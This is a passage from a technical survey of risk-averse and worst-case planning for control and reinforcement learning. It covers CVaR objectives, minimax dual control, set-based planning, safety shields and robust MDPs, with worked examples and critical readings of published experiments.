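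*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) combines this learning with the game. The opponent chooses the disturbances and the unknown response $B$ to the action, with $B$ drawn from a bounded set that can include both signs. The controller keeps a running total of how badly each candidate $B$ has predicted the system's past movements. Once the data favour one sign strongly enough, the controller applies the certainty-equivalent action. The evidence required grows with the square of the current error.

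Before that point the controller randomises. It keeps the average squared size of the action at the certainty-equivalent level but picks the direction at random, favouring the sign that the data better support. With no data, it can steer at full strength to the left or right with equal probability. The cautious rule would barely act in the same situation and would learn almost nothing. Randomising also stops the opponent from choosing the disturbance that is worst for a known action.

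Rantzer proves that the expected cost stays below $\gamma^2$ times the total squared disturbance for every $B$ in the set. The theorem gives a factor of about 9.7 for the ship with $b$ equal to +1 or −1 and weights of 0.65 on the squared error and 0.5 on the squared action. The result requires a single action variable, a fully visible state, and exact knowledge of how the system moves when no action is applied.

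*Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (Kjellqvist, 2024) treats a related problem in which part of the state is hidden. The controller can measure the size of the error but not its direction, much as someone aligning an antenna can measure the signal's strength without knowing which way to turn it. Kjellqvist derives a simple controller that fixes the strength of its response in advance and learns only the sign, which it sometimes loses and has to relearn. This controller is not optimal, but it guarantees a finite limit on how much the system amplifies disturbances. Kjellqvist conjectures that no fixed linear controller can stabilise this system.

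## Planning for the worst part of the outcome distribution

A controller with exponential cost has to keep track of its past costs as well as its belief. An agent that maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a given fraction of runs with the lowest returns, has a similar problem, because whether a run counts among the worst depends on its total return, including rewards already received.

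### What the planner has to remember

Suppose a delivery robot has two jobs in a day. The morning delivery pays 20 if the customer is at home, which happens nine times in ten, and nothing otherwise. In the afternoon the robot can take a routine job that pays 5, or drive to a shop that pays 12 if it is open and nothing if it is shut. The robot gives the shop a 50% chance of being open, and the morning's result does not change that belief. The robot maximises CVaR over the worst 20% of days.

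| After a failed delivery | After a successful delivery | Average return | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Shop | 24 | 13 |
| Routine job | Routine job | 23 | 15 |
| Routine job | Shop | 23.9 | 12.5 |
| Shop | Routine job | 23.1 | 15.5 |

The best plan is to gamble after a failed delivery and play safe after a successful one. The robot's belief about the shop is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the belief cannot carry out this plan.

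One way to see why the morning matters is to write CVaR as the result of choosing a target $w$ and paying for any shortfall:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_w \Big\{ w - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(w - Z,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

The target for the best plan is 25. After a failed delivery the robot is 25 short, so every unit it earns counts equally, and the shop is better because it yields 6 on average while the routine job yields 5. After a successful delivery the robot needs only 5 more, so the routine job is better because it yields exactly 5, while the shop falls short half the time. A planner that remembers the reward so far can therefore find the best plan.

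The planner can remember something else instead, which comes from the dual form of CVaR, the version with an opponent who distorts the probabilities:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\, \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1$$

At the 20% level, the opponent's factor $\xi$ for a whole day can be at most 5. In the morning, the opponent uses the full factor of 5 to raise the chance of a failed delivery from 10% to 50%. If the delivery fails, the opponent can't raise any later probabilities, so the robot does best by maximising its average. The chance of a successful delivery has fallen from 90% to 50%, so if the delivery succeeds, the opponent can multiply later probabilities by up to 9, which is more than enough to make the shop certain to be shut.

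The remaining risk level $y$ starts at $\alpha$, and each reweighting multiplies it by $\xi$. A planner that tracks $y$ alongside its belief does not need to remember the reward. When $y$ reaches 1, the opponent can no longer reweight outcomes, and the agent is risk-neutral for the rest of the run.

### One budget for wrong models and bad luck

Rigter and colleagues apply this idea to an agent that does not know the transition probabilities of its world. They prove that CVaR then covers both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, because the opponent's changes to the two share a single limit. The opponent can multiply a model's prior probability and the probability of each transition in a run by different factors, but for every model and every run, the product of these factors can be at most $1/\alpha$. In their taxi example with a level of 10%, the limit is 10, so an opponent that makes a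 jammed city twice as likely can still make a particular series of red lights in that city five times as likely.

There may be infinitely many models, so nobody can solve the problem in this form directly. Rigter and colleagues turn it into a game in which the opponent changes only the transition probabilities averaged over the agent's belief. This has the same effect, since those averages depend on both the belief and the models. The game's state consists of the visible state $s$, the history $h$ and the remaining level $y$, and its value is

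$$V(s,h,y) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} \xi(s')\,\Pr(s' \mid s,h,a)\, V\big(s',h',\,y\,\xi(s')\big) \Big]$$

The agent acts, and the opponent reweights the possible next states by factors of at most $1/y$, keeping the total probability at one. The next state follows the reweighted probabilities, and the history grows by one step. Starting the game at $y = \alpha$ gives the best achievable CVaR.

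In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues used an equation of this kind for tasks with known probabilities, computing values for every state at a range of risk levels. When the model is unknown, there are too many histories to compute values for all of them, so Rigter and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many runs from the present situation and concentrates on the branches that look most important.

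The opponent makes this search harder because it can choose among infinitely many reweightings. The algorithm starts with one random reweighting and adds others slowly, so a point in the tree with 100,000 visits has only about ten. It picks each new one by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the values of the reweightings tried so far and uses it to predict which untried one could plausibly be worst for the agent. Rigter and colleagues prove that with enough additions this finds a nearly optimal reweighting with high probability.

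The search also cannot use the shortcut in Guez and colleagues' risk-neutral planner, which needs only one sampled model per simulated run. The opponent's options in this search depend on the averaged probabilities, so the algorithm must compute the belief at every new point in the tree. This is practical only for simple priors.

In one of the small 2021 experiments, a betting game, the agent began with 10 and could stake up to 10 in each of six rounds. It did not know its chance of winning a round. The average chance under the prior was 10 in 11, but the true chance could be far lower, which would make a run of losses likely. Six losses in a row have a probability of about 1.9% under this prior. For a planner that replaces the unknown chance with its average, the probability is one in 1.8 million. Rigter and colleagues tested such a planner at the 3% level, and it ended with nothing in the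 worst 3% of 2,000 games. Their own planner averaged 9.98 in the worst 3%, but it hardly bet, and its overall average was only 10.00. The risk-neutral planner averaged 59.36 overall and ended with nothing in the worst 3%.

In a second task, a car chose between kinds of road whose travel times it did not know well. A section of highway took 1, 2 or 18 units of time, and a section of lane took 7 or 8. The car lost a point per unit of time and gained 80 on arrival.

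| Planner in the driving task | Mean of worst 3% | Mean of worst 20% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral tree search | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |
| Risk-averse tree search, 20% level | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| Risk-averse tree search, 3% level | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |
| Policy gradient, 20% level | 10.05 | 24.70 | 49.67 |
| Policy gradient, 3% level | 23.92 | 25.38 | 28.97 |
| Average model, 20% level | 4.20 | 20.42 | 36.64 |
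| Average model, 3% level | 20.65 | 26.11 | 30.13 |

At the 3% level, the tree search improved the worst runs by about 18 points but lowered the average return by about 21 points. Policy gradient, which adjusts a policy directly from simulated runs, did slightly better than tree search at 3% and worse at 20%. Tree search was more reliable across the tests.

In the betting game at the 20% level, the CVaR methods scored between 19.3 and 20.8, with standard errors of about 1, so the scores are too close to rank. The clearest advantage of search there was speed, as it took 79 seconds per game, while computing a full table of values took 8,620 seconds. In the driving task, replacing Bayesian optimisation with random reweightings lowered the result at the 3% level from 23.51 to 16.06, even with twice as many simulations.

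### Guarding against only one source of uncertainty

A designer may want the agent to be careful about wrong models but neutral about luck. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) defines a CVaR that does this. It takes a policy's expected return in each model the agent considers possible, which averages out the luck, and then averages over the worst fraction of models. A taxi with this objective avoids roads that may turn out to be jammed. Once it knows the city, it takes the route that is fastest on average, even if the traffic lights make the travel time vary widely.

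Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that this suits systems such as self-driving cars, which they describe as nearly deterministic, so most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives another reason for neutrality about luck: good and bad luck average out when a policy runs many times in the same environment. A mistake about the environment affects every run.

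Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use exponential utility in most of their experiments, which therefore provide little evidence about CVaR itself. In a test on pricing financial options, the CVaR policy was overly cautious, and so was the policy with the mildest exponential risk aversion. Policies with ten and a hundred times as much risk aversion behaved much like a risk-neutral one. More risk aversion should make a policy more cautious, so noisy training may have caused the differences.

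Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, treat all uncertainty about the return as chance. They train one network to predict the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the future return, and a second to choose actions with a high CVaR. The second network receives the risk level as an input, so a user can change it after training. For a normal distribution the CVaR has a simple form,

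$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu - \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. At the 2% level this subtracts 2.42 standard deviations from the mean. But Tang and colleagues print $\phi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$ as the multiplier, which subtracts only 0.79 at 2% and still subtracts 0.29 at 100%, where CVaR should equal the mean. If their program used the printed formula, the policies differed less in their aversion to risk than their labels suggest.

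In simulated driving, the policy at the 2% level completed every left turn without a collision, even when traffic was faster and denser than in training. It also completed every highway merge in the training conditions, but in heavier or faster traffic it completed only 1% to 7% of merges, with collisions in at most 1% of runs. The policy at the 60% level completed 70% to 94%, with collisions in at most 2%. An ordinary method that maximises average return completed 95% to 99%, with collisions in 1% to 5%.

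Tang and colleagues treat some hidden state as chance. Each simulated driver has a fixed tendency to yield, ignore the car or accelerate. The policy receives only the current positions, headings and speeds of nearby vehicles, so it cannot build a belief about a driver from earlier behaviour.

A risk level that is sensible in one situation can stop a robot from moving in another. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in crowd navigation with a policy that learns which risk level to use at each moment, within a safety layer that enforces a CVaR constraint. The robot sees where the obstacles are, so only the obstacles' future movement is uncertain.

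### Plans the agent later rejects

Suppose the delivery robot finds nobody at home. Its morning plan was to drive to the shop. If it now compares its options by CVaR over the worst 20% of afternoons, the shop scores 0 and the routine job scores 5, so it abandons the plan even though its beliefs about the shop and its risk level haven't changed. Decision theorists call this time inconsistency.

Both of the robot's calculations are correct. In the morning it was guarding against the worst 20% of days. A failed delivery already put the day in that group, and only the group's average mattered. In the afternoon it is guarding against the worst 20% of afternoons that follow a failed delivery, which are the worst 2% of all days. A robot that restarts the calculation takes the routine job whatever happened in the morning, which lowers the CVaR of the whole day from 15.5 to 15.

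The first remedy is static CVaR, which applies the measure once, to the total return. The planner stores the reward so far or the remaining level $y$ and follows the plan it made at the start. The objective is clear, but it depends on where the designer sets the start of a run. It also makes the agent take more risk after bad luck, which the designer may not want.

Static CVaR can also leave the agent indifferent between good and poor choices. At the 10% level, only days with a failed delivery count for this robot. After a successful delivery, it could sit idle all afternoon without affecting its CVaR. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and proposes choosing whichever of them has the highest average return.

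The second remedy is nested CVaR, also called iterated or dynamic CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step:

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ R(b,a) + \gamma\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(b')\big) \Big]$$

Here $R(b,a)$ is the average reward under the current belief $b$, and $b'$ is the next belief, which depends on what the agent observes. The planner works backwards from the last step, so each decision accounts for the choices the agent will make later. In the delivery example, it picks the routine job in both cases, and the robot has no reason to change its plan. The planner needs no memory beyond the belief.

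A drawback of nested CVaR is that its pessimism compounds. Suppose a machine runs for ten steps and breaks a part with probability 0.1 at each, independently. On average it breaks one part per run, and in the worst 10% of runs it breaks about 2.8. Nested CVaR at the 10% level counts a breakage at every step, because breakages make up the whole worst tenth of outcomes each time. The run is therefore valued as if all ten parts broke, which happens once in ten billion runs. With a long enough horizon, using a modest risk level at each step is almost the same as planning for the worst possible run.

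### Nested and per-step CVaR with hidden states

Fast planners for risk-averse POMDPs are recent. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) adapts three standard planning algorithms to nested CVaR. The algorithms represent a belief as a set of sampled states (particles), simulate possible next beliefs, and average the values of the worst ones.

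Pariente and Indelman prove that the error of one of these planners shrinks as the number of simulated beliefs grows. But their bound on this error grows rapidly with risk aversion, because an error in a rare bad branch can be multiplied by $1/\alpha$ at every step. With ten steps left, the bound includes a factor of 55 for a risk-neutral planner and about 1.2 billion at the 10% level ($\alpha = 0.1$). The actual error may be far smaller, but at the 10% level the bound is uninformative for any practical number of simulations.

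Pariente and Indelman tested the other two planners at the 10% level on two tasks: chasing a target with noisy range sensors, and navigating with position readings whose accuracy depends on location. The nested CVaR of the cost was 17% to 51% lower than with the risk-neutral versions. However, they compared the planners only on this criterion, and they estimated it from five simulated beliefs per step over three steps, so the worst 10% of each set of five was just the single worst sample.

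Nested CVaR has a further weakness when the state is hidden. It accounts for the risk of bad future beliefs but still averages the immediate reward over the present belief. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, point this out and propose instead applying CVaR to the immediate cost over the states the agent might be in, and taking an ordinary average over the future.

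For the bridge that is rotten with probability 0.05, the three versions of CVaR lead to three different choices at the same 10% level.

| CVaR applied to | Cross | Inspect first | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return (static) | −45 | −4.1 | 2 | Detour |
| Value of the next belief (nested) | 4.5 | 1 | 2 | Cross |
| Immediate reward (per step) | −45 | 2.4 | 2 | Inspect |

The nested planner crosses the bridge without inspecting it. It values crossing at its plain average, since the reward comes before the agent learns anything more. It also assigns a lower value to inspecting, because a bad reading would leave the agent with a less favorable belief. If the designer records the same reward one step later, after the agent has seen whether the bridge held, the nested value of crossing falls to −45 and the agent takes the detour.

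The per-step planner has an extra reason to gather information. Pariente and Indelman prove that, on average, learning something never raises the CVaR of a cost, so gathering information first tends to reduce the penalties the planner expects. Their method changes only the calculation of the immediate cost, so it needs no new planning algorithm. The error from simulating future beliefs no longer depends on the risk level, and the error from using a limited number of particles grows by $1/\alpha$ only once instead of at every step. Like those for nested CVaR, these guarantees assume that the planner has the correct model. They limit errors in its calculations but do not establish how much experience an agent would need to learn the model.

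Pariente and Indelman compared risk-neutral, nested and per-step planners on four tasks, with 500 runs for each planner. In a pursuit task, certain areas gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1, so the average reward was zero. With one of the two search algorithms, the risk-neutral planner spent about four steps per run in these areas, while the nested and per-step planners almost never entered them. A robot that knew exactly where it was would face the same odds, so hidden state was not the main danger.

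When the robot had to push an object past an obstacle, the per-step planner with the same search algorithm reduced collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per run, but it reached the goal in only 33% of runs, compared with 64% for the risk-neutral planner. The nested planner had 2.18 collisions per run and reached the goal in 71% of runs. Pariente and Indelman attribute the per-step planner's low success rate to the chosen risk level, since the route to the goal runs close to the obstacle.

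These comparisons do not isolate the effect of risk aversion. In the navigation task, the risk-neutral planner had an average return of −104.1, while the per-step planner had −23.3. A planner that maximises average return should do at least as well on that measure as the per-step planner, so part of the gap must come from poor search. Pariente and Indelman allowed four seconds of planning per step and tuned every planner, including the risk-neutral ones, to do well on the per-step criterion.

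They also state that per-step planning gave the best static CVaR of the total return in every task, but in their own results, nested planning with the same search algorithm did better in navigation (−76.6 against −86.2) and in a Pac-Man task (−41.6 against −45.5). With the other algorithm, per-step planning in Pac-Man reduced collisions with ghosts from 0.73 to 0.53 per run, but it lowered the average return from −5.2 to −14.3 and barely improved the worst runs (a static CVaR of −42.7 instead of −43.0).

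## Planning for every state that has not been ruled out

CVaR and exponential cost both start from a probability for every outcome, which an imagined opponent then distorts. A designer who lacks reliable probabilities but knows which events are possible can use another kind of worst-case planning. The agent keeps track of every state consistent with what it has seen and done, and chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

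### The set update and the minimax recursion

Let $B$ be the set of states the agent might be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new set is

$$B_{a,o} = \{\, s' : T(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(s',a,o) > 0 \,\}$$

After each action, the agent collects every state the action could have led to and deletes those in which it could not have observed what it did. This is Bayes' rule with all positive probabilities treated alike, so the agent only needs to know which probabilities are zero.

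Suppose each step has a cost $c(a,o)$ that the agent can see. The lowest total cost it can guarantee from $B$ is

$$V(B) = \min_a \max_o \big[\, c(a,o) + V(B_{a,o}) \,\big]$$

where the maximum covers every observation that could follow $a$ from some state in $B$.

Take a grid of nine cells, with columns a to c and rows 1 to 3, as on a chessboard. A robot starts at a1 and has to reach c3, and one of the other seven cells contains a hidden pit. The robot moves one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically, at a cost of 1 per move. A fall costs 100 and ends the run. The robot feels a draught whenever the pit is directly beside, above or below it. In one possible run it never feels one:

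| Moves so far | Position | Where the pit could be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a1 | a3, b2, b3, c1, c2 |
| 1 | a2 | b3, c1, c2 |
| 2 | a3 | c1, c2 |
| 3 | b3 | c1, c2 |
| 4 | c3 (goal) | c1 |

At a2, the robot knows that a3 and the central cell b2 are both safe, and each is two moves from the goal. If it went to b2 and felt a draught, the pit could be in b3 or c2, the only two cells that lead to the goal. It would have to go round to a3 or c1 to find out which, and the whole trip could take eight moves. From a3, it can tell at once whether b3 is safe. If the pit is in b3, the robot goes back through a2, b2 and c2, and the whole trip takes six moves. The planner therefore picks a3.

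If the robot had felt a draught at a2, the pit would be in a3 or b2. The worst-case planner would then go back through a1 and along the bottom row, also taking six moves in total. Cutting through b2 would save two moves. An agent that minimised average loss would take that shortcut if it put the chance of a pit there below about 2%, but the worst-case planner would avoid it however small the chance.

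The set of possible states is enough for planning here because the robot sees its own costs. If past costs depend on the hidden state, as with the leaking pump, the planner must also store the highest cost that could have built up on the way to each possible state.

### From bounded disturbances to learned summaries

Control theorists developed this approach for systems whose disturbances have known limits but no known distribution. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) credit Witsenhausen with the idea of replacing the belief with a set, and Schweppe with a practical approximation that encloses the set in an ellipsoid. Bertsekas and Rhodes showed that if the disturbances have limited total energy, the set is exactly an ellipsoid, and its centre and shape matrix follow the equations of the Kalman filter. If each disturbance has its own limit at every moment, the set has a more complicated shape, so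 their method computes an ellipsoid that contains it. The controller must then guard against every state in that ellipsoid, including some that may be impossible.

*On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) treats nature as an adversary that chooses the disturbances to a control system. The controller has to keep the system inside a "target tube", a set of permitted states for each time step. Suppose a boat must stay within 10 metres of the middle of a channel. At each step the current can push it up to 2 metres either way, and the rudder can correct up to 1 metre. Working backwards, the boat must be within 9 metres of the middle with one step to go and within 8 metres with two. With nine steps to go it must be within 1 metre, and with ten no controller can guarantee success.

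When the controller sees the state exactly, this backward calculation finds all the states from which it can always succeed. From any other state, disturbances can force a failure. With noisy measurements, Bertsekas and Rhodes narrow the tube by the size of the estimation ellipsoid and then control the estimate instead of the state. This gives only a sufficient condition, so a safe controller may exist even when the condition is not met. They avoided the exact solution because it seemed to involve all the difficulties of dual control.

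Bertsekas and Rhodes (1973), in *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems*, asked more generally what a worst-case controller must remember. They identified conditions under which the controller splits into an estimator and a rule that acts on the estimate, but the split simplifies computation only for a limited class of problems. Baras and Patel (1998), in *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, obtained a similar split for nonlinear systems with persistent bounded noise. Kjellqvist showed that the controller's memory can stay finite-dimensional in minimax dual control if each measurement is consistent with only a bounded number of states.

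All of this requires a model. Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems*, extend the approach to agents that have to learn from recorded observations and costs. They judge a plan by the highest cost it could incur at any single step, so the planner does not need to add up hidden past costs. With a known model, the recursion becomes

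$$V_t(B) = \min_a \max\Big\{ \max_{s \in B} c(s,a),\ \max_o V_{t+1}(B_{a,o}) \Big\}$$

Another summary of the history can replace $B$ if it gives the same worst-case cost for each action and the same set of possible next summaries. These are worst-case versions of the two conditions that Sinha and Mahajan set for expected reward.

An approximate summary may get the worst-case cost wrong by up to $\epsilon_t$ and the set of next summaries wrong by up to $\delta_t$. Dave and colleagues measure the second error by the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point in one set lies from the nearest point in the other. Let $L_{t+1}$ be the steepest rate at which the planner's next value changes with the summary. They define

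$$\alpha_t = \max(\epsilon_t,\ \alpha_{t+1} + L_{t+1}\,\delta_t), \qquad \alpha_{T+1} = 0$$

and prove that the resulting plan's worst-case cost is at most $2\alpha_0$ above the best possible. Errors in predicting the next summary add up over time, while errors in predicting cost do not. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$, $L = 1$ and a final step $T = 8$, the loss is at most 2.6.

In the first example from Dave and colleagues, an agent repairs a wall while an attacker damages it from the other side. The agent sees the attacker's position only roughly. The researchers knew the rules of this task and rounded the attacker's possible positions to a coarser grid, which cut computing time by 31% to 50%. They compared the highest damage in 5,000 random runs from each of six starting positions. It was the same as with the exact set of possible positions in four cases, and rounding raised it from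 2 to 3 in the other two.

In the second example, an agent chases a target around a 9 × 9 grid with obstacles, sees the target's position with an error of up to one cell, and tries to end as close to it as possible. Dave and colleagues trained neural networks on 30 million recorded runs to compress the history into 24 numbers and predict which observations could come next. In eight-step chases, an agent using this learned summary had a smaller worst final distance than one using only the latest observation for five of six starting positions, and the same distance for the sixth. In four-step chases, its worst final distance was smaller for three positions and the same for the other three.

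The paper calls this a toy problem, which is fair given how much data the method needs. To find what could follow a given history, the method collects the recorded runs that share that history and lists what happened next. Even a small grid needs millions of runs, and the list omits any event that never occurred in the data. The guarantee holds only if the errors stay within $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ for every possible history, which a finite sample cannot establish. The reported worst costs are the highest from 1,000 random runs, and a deliberate opponent could cause higher ones.

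### Shields

A designer can instead use the set of possible states only to block dangerous actions, and leave all other decisions to an ordinary learning agent. This kind of filter is called a shield. If the robot in the grid detects a draught at a2, the shield blocks moves to a3 and b2. The agent doesn't have to fall into a pit to learn to avoid pits, so it can be safe from its first training run.

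*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined shields with deep reinforcement learning. The designer lists the forbidden states and the goal states. A program then finds every set $B$ of possible states from which some policy avoids the forbidden states for certain and reaches a goal with probability one. The shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow leaves the agent with another such set. Like the target tube, this rules out states from which failure is not yet certain but no policy can guarantee avoiding it. The exact probabilities don't matter, because two beliefs that give nonzero probability to the same states are either both safe or both unsafe.

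Carr and colleagues tested this on six grid tasks with a standard learning algorithm, REINFORCE. An agent can break the safety rule at most once per episode, and these are average counts over 5,000 episodes:

| Training condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
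| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from using the same model for the shield and the simulated task. The effect of removing the shield is less predictable. An agent that loses its shield suddenly has never learned why some actions are bad, because it relied on the shield. Removing the shield gradually lets the agent experience a few penalties while most mistakes are still blocked, and the agent keeps most of its safe behaviour.

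Shields also helped agents learn the task. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47, so it received the reward often enough to learn from it. Telling the agent which states were possible, without blocking any actions, helped less and did not prevent violations. In another task, an unshielded agent became too cautious without any built-in rule. It learned to hide in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach. Its return was −100, and the best possible was 991.

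### Building a shield from parts

A task with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ possible sets of states. The smallest trap maze in the next set of experiments has 37 states, and therefore about 137 billion sets. To keep the computation manageable, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a task into overlapping parts, such as the four quarters of a maze, and computes a small shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it.

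The experiments covered four kinds of task: crossing a maze with hidden traps (Obstacle), driving a rover with limited fuel (Refuel), escaping a faster robot (Evade) and catching a robot before it leaves (Intercept). For each task, the table gives the largest version that a single shield could handle and the largest version tried. Each computation had a time limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

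| Task and grid width | States in whole task | Time for single shield (s) | States in a part | Time for local shields (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, 20 | 401 | Timed out | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuel, 10 | 1,201 | 816 | 651 | 150 |
| Refuel, 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 1,235 | 860 |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
| Evade, 16 | Timed out | Timed out | 14,501 | 9,601 |
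| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 4,705 | 450 |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but the sizes they report show a smaller one. The largest whole task with a known size has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest task that a single shield handled. They could not count the states in the biggest Evade task. If each of its sixteen parts had 14,501 states and none overlapped, the total would be about 232,000, or 22 times as many as in the largest single-shield task.

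Agents with local shields had no violations during or after learning. During learning, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with no shield. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs and the unshielded agent in 40%. The violation counts for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those in the 2022 study of six tasks, so they probably come from that study.

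The 2025 paper also contains a proof that no sequence of actions allowed by all the local shields can reach a forbidden state. The proof does not show that an allowed action always exists. If the agent might be in either of two quarters, the only safe action in one may be unsafe in the other, in which case the combined shield blocks every action.

### Wrong models and unlikely disasters

A shield doesn't need probabilities, but it needs a correct list of what can happen. In the trap maze, each move takes the agent one or two cells. If the designer had left out the two-cell moves, the shield would let the agent step towards a trap two cells away. The agent can sometimes detect such a mistake when an observation rules out every state in its set, but by then it may already have reached a forbidden state.

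Listing transitions that never occur is safer than leaving out real ones. Carr, Junges and colleagues prove that a shield that only has to avoid forbidden states still works if its model includes extra transitions, although it may block more actions than necessary. If the shield must also keep the goal reachable, the list has to be exact, because an extra transition could make the goal look reachable when it isn't. Even then, the agent is certain to reach the goal eventually only if it keeps trying all the allowed actions, and there is no limit on how long that could take. In Evade, a shielded agent acting at random escaped in only 8% of episodes.

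The designer must also list every state the agent has to avoid. A shield against collisions will not stop a rover from running out of fuel unless the list includes an empty tank.

Treating every possible event alike can also leave the agent with no permitted move. If the robot in the grid feels a draught at a1, the pit is in a2 or b1. One of these cells is safe, but a shield against falls has to block both. If the draught sensor misses a nearby pit once in a million readings, "no draught" is a possible reading wherever the pit is, so it never removes a cell from the set of possible pit locations. Even if it feels no draught at a1, the robot can't rule out a2 or b1, and the shield keeps it at a1 forever. The designer could tell the planner to ignore events that are unlikely enough, but that requires at least rough probabilities, and the guarantee no longer covers the ignored events.

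## Worst-case planning when the model's probabilities are uncertain

Designers often know roughly how likely events are, but not their exact probabilities. If a drone drifts off course in 11 of 100 test flights, the true chance of drift is probably near 11%, but 6% or 18% would also fit the data. A shield would use only the fact that drift is possible, while an ordinary planner would treat 11% as exact. Robust planning is a compromise in which the designer gives a range for each probability, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable probabilities in those ranges. The agent assumes the worst about the probabilities, but still averages over the outcomes that could occur under them.

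### Nature's choice at each step

A robust MDP replaces the transition function $T$ with an uncertainty set of transition functions. At each step the agent picks an action and nature picks the probabilities of the next states. (H-infinity control also has an opponent, but that one picks disturbances.) Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked out the theory in 2005. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, state the central equation for costs. For rewards it becomes

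$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{T(s,a)\,\in\,\mathcal{T}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

where $\mathcal{T}(s,a)$ contains the probability distributions that nature may use after action $a$ in state $s$. This is the ordinary MDP equation with a minimum inserted.

When the set consists of an interval for each probability, the minimum expected value is easy to compute. Suppose an action can lead to states worth 10, 4 and 0, with probabilities in the ranges 0.5 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.05 to 0.2. The planner first assigns each state its lowest probability, for a total of 0.65. It then adds as much of the remaining 0.35 as the range allows to the worst state, which is 0.15, and adds the other 0.20 to the second worst. The resulting probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which give the action a worst-case value of 6.2. A planner that used the estimates 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 would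 value it at 7.5.

### Rectangularity

The robust equation takes the worst-case transition probabilities separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the choice of probabilities for one state-action pair never restricts the choice for another, a property called (s,a)-rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how this assumption lets planners adapt standard MDP algorithms. Without it, the worst probabilities for one state may rule out the worst probabilities for another, so the planner can no longer treat each state separately.

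The rectangularity assumption is often false, and then it makes the agent too pessimistic. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the first of two actions leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, and the second action has the reverse probabilities. Suppose $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. A rectangular planner ignores the link between the two actions and assumes that each has only a 0.1 chance of success. If the good state has a reward of 1 and the bad state has a reward of 0, this planner prefers a guaranteed reward of 0.2 to the coin toss, even though the coin toss has an expected reward of 0.5 for every possible $p$.

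Pessimism also compounds over separate estimates, much as it does over steps in nested CVaR. Suppose a task has 20 independently estimated probabilities, and each has a 2.5% chance of lying at or beyond the unfavourable end of its range. The chance that all 20 do so is about one in $10^{32}$, but a rectangular planner may still plan for a model in which all 20 are at their unfavourable ends.

In return for assuming rectangularity, the designer doesn't have to decide whether nature fixes its probabilities once or chooses again each time the agent returns to a state. Iyengar proved that the value of a rectangular robust MDP is the same either way, with either a finite horizon or discounted rewards. The agent sees the state, so its best policy needs no memory. Nature therefore faces the same problem at every visit and gains nothing by changing its probabilities.

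### Fixed and changing probabilities when the state is hidden

Iyengar's argument fails when the agent cannot see the state, because the agent then needs memory. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) proved that in robust POMDPs the best achievable value can depend on whether nature must keep the probabilities it first chooses, even if the uncertainty set is rectangular.

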